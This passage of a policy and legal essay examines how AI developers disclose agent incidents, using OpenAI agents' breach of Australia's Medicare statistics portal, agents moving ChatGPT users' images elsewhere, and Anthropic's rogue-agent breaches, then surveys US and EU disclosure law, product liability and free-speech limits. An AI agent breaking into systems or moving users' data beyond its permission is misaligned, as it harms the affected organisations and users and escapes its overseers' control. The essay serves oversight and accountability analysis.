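The government therefore heard about the breach 84 days after it happened, going by the published dates, or 83 days if both dates are in Australian time. More than half of that delay passed before OpenAI knew what had happened. A company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed, but it chooses how closely it monitors its agents. OpenAI admitted in its report on Hugging Face that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

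The government was partly responsible for the last two weeks of delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Services Australia didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and that the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. The agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

### Reasons for waiting

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age.

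A quick review can also miss things. Anthropic wanted to disclose its first three breaches quickly, so it had an AI agent search the records of 141,006 test runs. IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the search missed a set of records containing the January breach. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR. The incomplete account in July still let three organisations start checking their systems, and Anthropic later corrected it. Kwon drew the same lesson from the Medicare case, telling the inquiry that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

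Another reason to delay an announcement is that criminals may exploit the flaw before the victim closes it. Services Australia took the portal offline on September 15, so an announcement on September 10 would have been risky. That risk justifies waiting a few days to tell the public, but not to tell the victim, who can't close a flaw without knowing about it.

OpenAI also lets each affected organisation decide whether and when to go public, and several have asked for confidentiality, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article relaying the BBC's reporting. A company can reasonably ask for this if the incident affected nobody else. But the article also reports at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but OpenAI admitted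 that this wasn't an appropriate use of it. If one of those images ended up on a website, the site's owner might ask for confidentiality even though the user would want to know where her picture had gone.

### What OpenAI told Services Australia

OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal failed the first requirement of plain language, because its intended readers couldn't easily find it. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Albanese later called this way of notifying the government unacceptable.

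Security staff could probably understand the email. OpenAI listed what the model had read, reported "no evidence" that it had accessed patient-level records or personal information, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", which normally means a weakness that someone could exploit, even though its own agent had already exploited it. Services Australia spent the next few days confirming that the weakness existed, and rated the impact as low.

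The minister responsible for the agency also needed to know whether OpenAI was about to announce the breach. On September 18, one of her staff was trying to work this out from news reports about the company's disclosure policy.

Ordinary Australians needed to know whether anyone had seen their health records and whether they should do anything. OpenAI could have told them with something like this, which has a reading grade of 5.6:

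> In June, one of our AI agents broke into the Medicare statistics website. It saw some files that were not public. We have found no sign that it saw anyone's health records, and you don't need to do anything. We found out in August and told the government in September.

A company would most like to leave out the last sentence. People need it to judge how far to trust the company's next statement, even though it doesn't help anyone protect their records.

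### Making developers' accounts checkable

AISI's test of Mythos Preview was useful because people no longer had to take Anthropic's word for what the model could do. But developers often have some control over what outside evaluators publish. In November 2025, METR disclosed that its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that it had changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

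Evaluators also need to test the version that people will use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, although OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

Access has since improved somewhat. Anthropic agreed to let METR see records from outside the period of its breaches and to let employees share confidential information. In November, Amodei proposed that the law should require AI companies to host evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. OpenAI has also announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. Such evaluators could see an incident when the company does, which would make it much harder for the company to withhold the news. But the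 public would gain little if the company could still stop them from publishing.

Fixed deadlines would help with the period after discovery. OpenAI released a disclosure framework in September, and Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that it disclosed six incidents at the same time. According to the news reports the minister's staff read, OpenAI promised to publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. But a company that decides for itself when an incident is "ready" can delay the start of the six days.

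It would be better to count the deadline from the day the developer discovers the incident. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill in the US Congress that would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous incidents to the government, and let them add details later. Under a similar seven-day rule for telling victims, Services Australia would have been told by August 19, about three weeks sooner. But such a rule would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, and it could make companies less eager to look for incidents. Developers would therefore also need a duty to review what their agents do.

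Penalties for false statements deter lying only if they are large compared with what a company gains by it. US regulators can already act against deceptive safety claims, and a new California law on AI risk disclosure allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to a Reuters explainer published by CNA. If a regulator caught one false statement in 10, the maximum fine would cost a company an average of $100,000 per lie. That is less than a fifth of what OpenAI says it spends each day on reviewing its agents' activity.

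Penalties should apply to companies that lie or don't bother to check, but not to those that make an honest mistake and correct it. If honest mistakes were penalized too, Anthropic would have done better to say nothing in July until it was sure it had found every breach. Statements like "we found no evidence" are the hardest to police, because they are true even if nobody looked. A developer should have to say what it searched and how. Anthropic's statement that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs was more useful than a bare assurance, because METR or a regulator could ask which runs it had left out.

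## What the law requires developers to disclose, and to whom

No general law in the United States requires an AI developer to tell the public that its model has behaved dangerously, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA published in September 2026. A company that sees alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behavior exposes personal data, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under industry-specific rules.

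Some laws require disclosure after something has gone wrong. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. If an AI agent sent a therapist's notes to a stranger, her clients might get a letter, depending on the state and on what the notes contained. These laws don't require anyone to warn the clients beforehand that agents sometimes do this.

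### Bills in Congress

Congress had not filled the gap by December 1, 2026. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the main proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in the House in July. It would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

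The biggest dispute is about state laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain because the president is a Republican.

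Other proposals rely more on reporting to officials. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Department of Commerce, which would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror. Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. It would require public reports on new models and incident reports to Commerce, and would override some state disclosure laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

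### California, New York and the European Union

Since Congress hasn't acted, the most detailed American rules are state laws. *California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as amended by *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the state adopted the amendment, which brought the act closer to California's law.

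In the European Union, the AI Act sets developers' duties, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to meet them. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is for developers of the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the act.

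| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must disclose** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced |
| **What the public gets** | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments | The same | A summary of the training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and risk report if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
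| **What officials get** | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts every two years | Technical documents on request, incident reports and, under the code, the full framework and risk report |
| **When the public gets it** | By the time the company releases the model | The same | Training-data summary by release; the code sets no fixed date for the other summaries |
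| **Deadline for incidents** | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours from when the company knows or reasonably believes an incident has occurred; the same 24-hour rule | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| **What the public version may omit** | Details that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
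| **Plain language for the public?** | Not required | Not required | Not required for these documents |

California and New York both require developers to publish certain information "clearly and conspicuously", but that phrase refers to how easily people can find and see the information. Both states let developers put it in a system card, so a developer could comply by publishing a 200-page card that most of its users couldn't understand.

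California's law asks for plain wording in one place, the form for reporting an incident, which must include "a short and plain statement" of what happened. But the form goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts companies' reports from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must write an annual report about incidents, with the details combined and the names removed. New York has the same arrangement, starting a year later.

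A developer that removes details from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The description would help a journalist notice a gap, but it would help an ordinary reader less, because she would have to find the document first.

New York could go further without passing another law. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and may consider extra publication requirements that support safety and transparency. The office could try to use that power to require a two-page summary in plain language, tested on ordinary readers. A developer might object that the legislature chose to accept system cards, and a court might then have to decide how far the office's power extends.

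The European rules also mainly serve specialists. Kennedys explains that under the AI Act, developers prepare technical documents for the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) and information for companies that build products on their models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* says these companies need to understand the model well to build it into their products and meet their own obligations. An airline that buys a chatbot could benefit from this information, but its passengers would depend on what the airline chose to tell them.

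The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply to new models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can ask a developer for information, demand access to a model or have the model recalled.

### Which dangers the state laws cover

Both state laws are about "catastrophic risk", which they define in the same way. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

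- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out almost all personal risks. Suppose a chatbot gives a million people bad advice about a medicine and 200 of them end up in hospital, one at a time. That is well above the threshold of 50, but there was no single incident, and the advice doesn't fit any of the three kinds of conduct.

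It also leaves out some public risks. If a criminal directs a model through each step of an attack on a hospital, the attack probably isn't covered, because it has human oversight, even if more than 50 patients suffer serious harm. The same attack could be covered if he gives an agent the hospital's address and leaves it to work alone. This distinction makes sense in a law about AI acting on its own, but it probably excludes some attacks that are just as harmful to patients.

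The duty to report incidents is even narrower. Developers must report an incident if someone steals a model and this leads to death or injury, if a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, or if a loss of control kills or injures someone. They must also report when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

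OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably wouldn't have met this definition. Nobody reported a death or injury, and entering someone else's website isn't the same as deceiving OpenAI. Even if it had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it to California, not Australia. Neither state law requires a developer to notify the victim of an incident. Even when someone is in imminent danger, the developer only has to tell an appropriate authority.

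New York's 72-hour rule addresses one problem in the Medicare case, because a developer couldn't extend the deadline by investigating until it was certain that an incident had occurred. The 72 hours can start as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. It can correct its first report later.

### Notices that users must see

Other laws do require companies to tell users directly that they are talking to a machine, but usually nothing more. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The company must say that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the company knows the user is a child, it must repeat this at least every three hours and suggest a break. It must also disclose that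 companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

New York has required companion apps to give a similar reminder since November 2025, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

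These rules meet an important part of the plain-language test, because users get a short message while using the product. But the same message had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with a flattering chatbot. It doesn't tell users that the chatbot may praise a bad plan or that an agent may share their files.

SB 243 has stronger enforcement than the frontier laws because anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the office that runs the act can fine a company $1,000 a day if its statement of ownership and contacts is missing or false. A user may therefore have a claim if she never received the notice about companion chatbots, but not if she couldn't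 understand a system card.

### Claims that a product is safe

A developer can also break ordinary consumer law by falsely describing its product as safe. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists examples of harm, including encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of falsely calling ChatGPT trustworthy and reliable, and Iowa has added a separate claim about how autonomous agents are tested.

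No court has decided whether these accusations are true. If the states win, developers will have a reason to make fewer reassuring claims, or to disclose known problems alongside them. They might also say less overall. Consumer law can punish misleading silence as well as false statements, but a state would probably find it easier to show that the claim "safe for teenagers" is false than that a company should have volunteered a test result.

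SB 53 and the RAISE Act both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exception protects developers that make honest mistakes, but the bans don't require a developer to write a clearer account if its card is accurate but unreadable.

### Failure to warn

Someone injured by a product can sue its maker for failure to warn. Details differ between states, but she generally has to prove four things:

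1. The maker knew of the danger or could have known.
2. The danger wasn't obvious to ordinary users.
3. The maker didn't give an adequate warning.
4. An adequate warning would have prevented the harm.

The words "could have known" mean that a developer can't avoid the duty to warn simply by never testing whether its agent leaks files, if competent testing would have revealed the problem. Plain language also matters legally, because a warning that ordinary users can't find or understand may not be "adequate".

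*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known case of this kind against a chatbot developer. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued four months later, claiming that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and encouraged him to act on them.

The parents would need to show that OpenAI knew, or could have known, before April 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged this problem on the day the parents sued. The parents also claim that the company rushed the release of the model, GPT-4o, despite safety concerns.

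The danger may not have been obvious to the family. Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and parents who know that a homework tool gets facts wrong wouldn't necessarily expect it to become their son's confidant. They wouldn't learn of that risk from a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. OpenAI has pointed to its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. That advice is relevant to whether the chatbot responded well, but it went to Adam, not his parents.

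The parents also argue that a proper warning would have let them supervise or stop his use of ChatGPT. This is harder to prove, because nobody can observe what they would have done. Some American courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, which makes such a case easier to win. A developer could cite experiments in response, in which warnings hardly changed people's intentions. But those experiments tested warnings on chatbot users, and a parent who isn't attached to the chatbot might respond differently.

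OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. But the company may have had to warn even about misuse if it was foreseeable. Drug makers, for example, warn about overdoses.

The case is now one of 12 grouped together in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that eight of them appeared in the original request to coordinate the cases, and that five of those eight involved deaths. Lawyers expected four more suits, filed in October 2026, to join the group. By early December, there were no reports of a trial date in *Raine* or of a ruling on whether OpenAI should have warned the family.

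In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and then himself, to continue. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that OpenAI had objected to a parallel state-court suit over his mother's death. The judge decided only that both cases could go on at once, which is less than the headline may suggest.

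### Is a chatbot a product?

The strictest product liability rules apply to products, not services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the San Francisco cases, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the parents could still argue that OpenAI was negligent, but would lose the claims that don't require proof of negligence.

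The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. The National Law Review reports that the court held that the chatbot was a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that whether it was a product remained an open question.

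Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 order explains why accounts differ. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. But she was ruling on a request to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true. She let the failure-to-warn claim continue without deciding whether it would succeed. The case then settled, so no jury tested the facts and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

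The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The EU's new Product Liability Directive already classifies software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the directive, courts must consider a product's instructions and labelling when they decide whether it is defective.

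Even if a chatbot is a product, many of its failures may not support a product liability claim. Mondaq reports that in *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a gambling case, a federal court dismissed claims about addiction because New York requires a physical injury for product liability. Under that rule, the therapist whose agent leaked her notes would struggle to win, even if the developer had known about the leaks and not disclosed them, though she might have a claim under privacy or consumer law.

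Failure-to-warn claims are a poor fit for public risks because the plaintiff must show that the missing warning caused her harm. A notice in ChatGPT that the model could help criminals attack a hospital wouldn't stop the attack, so a patient harmed in it couldn't show that. A warning could help some bystanders. For example, a woman who knew that a chatbot could feed delusions might recognise the danger to a relative who talked to one all day. But a duty to inform the public about risks it can't avoid would have to come from a statute.

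A developer might also have a duty to warn others about a dangerous user, much as California's highest court held in *Tarasoff* (1976) that therapists must sometimes protect a patient's intended victim. OpenAI denies that it has such a duty in lawsuits over mass shootings in Canada (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*) and at Florida State University (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

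### The free-speech objection

A US legislature could require plain-language warnings, but a developer might challenge the law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak as well as its power to silence them.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose those costs. Under this test, a government can require businesses to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or too burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as protecting health.

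*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the *Zauderer* test. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice concerned services the clinics didn't provide and abortion was controversial. The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed clinics disclose that they were unlicensed, because California had shown only a hypothetical need for it. It noted that advertisements might have to carry the 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. But it said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

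In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that parts of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. Those parts made social media companies report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court reasoned that this forced companies to give their opinions on contested political subjects, which goes beyond describing the terms of a sale.

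A developer could use that decision to attack SB 53, since "catastrophic risk" is also a contested subject. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same appeals court objected to a law that required online companies to assess how their services might harm children. California could reply that SB 53 concerns the safety of a developer's own product and lets the developer set its own thresholds. Developers that already publish system cards also have less reason to sue.

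xAI has challenged a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. This is encouraging for disclosure laws, but it was an early ruling, and a list of data sources is easier to call factual than an estimate of danger.

Lawsuits for failure to warn raise a similar objection, because a jury that finds a warning inadequate is in effect telling the company to say more. Mondaq reports that courts in social media cases have not treated the First Amendment as a complete bar to such claims. Its article *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube on the ground that people can sue over a product's design even if they can't sue over its content.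 Meta expects to win on appeal.

### Which warnings would pass

These are possible results if a law required each statement, provided that it was true of the product:

| Required statement | Would it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You are talking to an AI, not a person." | Very likely | It is a short, undisputed fact about the product. |
| "In the standard test, this agent shared private files in 45 of 1,000 tasks." | Probably | It is a measurement, if the test is sound and the wording doesn't mislead. |
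| "This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong." | Probably | Tests could support it, though developers might dispute how often it happens. |
| "In tests, this model completed a simulated attack on a company's network." | Uncertain | It is factual, but the state would need to explain how telling customers helps. |
| "This model could contribute to human extinction." | Probably not | It is a prediction on which experts disagree. |

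Anthropic has told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks, which would make it harder for the company to call a required warning to that effect false. But the state would also be requiring the warning from developers that reject it. In 2023, a federal appeals court refused to let California require a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators had not found that it caused cancer. One international agency had classed it as a probable cause, but that wasn't enough to make the warning uncontroversial.

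A law could require companies to describe the dangers in their own words, but *NetChoice* suggests that this may compel them to state an opinion. Prescribing the exact words avoids that problem but may force a company to repeat a claim it disputes. Requiring companies to disclose their score on a standard test has the best chance of avoiding both objections.

The size of a required disclosure can also affect whether it survives a court challenge. In 2024, a federal judge blocked a California law that required labels on some AI-made election videos, partly because the label on a parody would have filled the whole screen. A two-line notice when a user connects her files should be much easier to defend than a page she has to read before every conversation.

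### What would settle the remaining questions

The San Francisco cases could establish whether ChatGPT is a product and whether "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is an adequate warning about emotional dependence. A jury's answer in one case would apply only to that case. A ruling by California's highest court would bind the state's other courts, and judges elsewhere could follow it.

The attorneys general could get a ruling on whether a company misleads people when it advertises safety but discloses the known exceptions only in a long technical document. This may be the best chance for a court to hold that a system card doesn't correct a misleading impression given to ordinary users. Such a ruling wouldn't help against a developer that made no safety claims.

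An appeals court ruling on AB 2013 or SB 53 would show how much a state can require developers to publish about their models. If the court applied the lenient test from *Zauderer*, legislators could require short factual notices with some confidence that courts would uphold them. A stricter test would put SB 53's risk summaries in doubt, though a notice that a chatbot is AI would probably survive.

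None of these rulings would require a developer to tell a hospital's patients that its model can help criminals shut the hospital down. A legislature would have to require that disclosure before a court could decide whether the state is allowed to require it.
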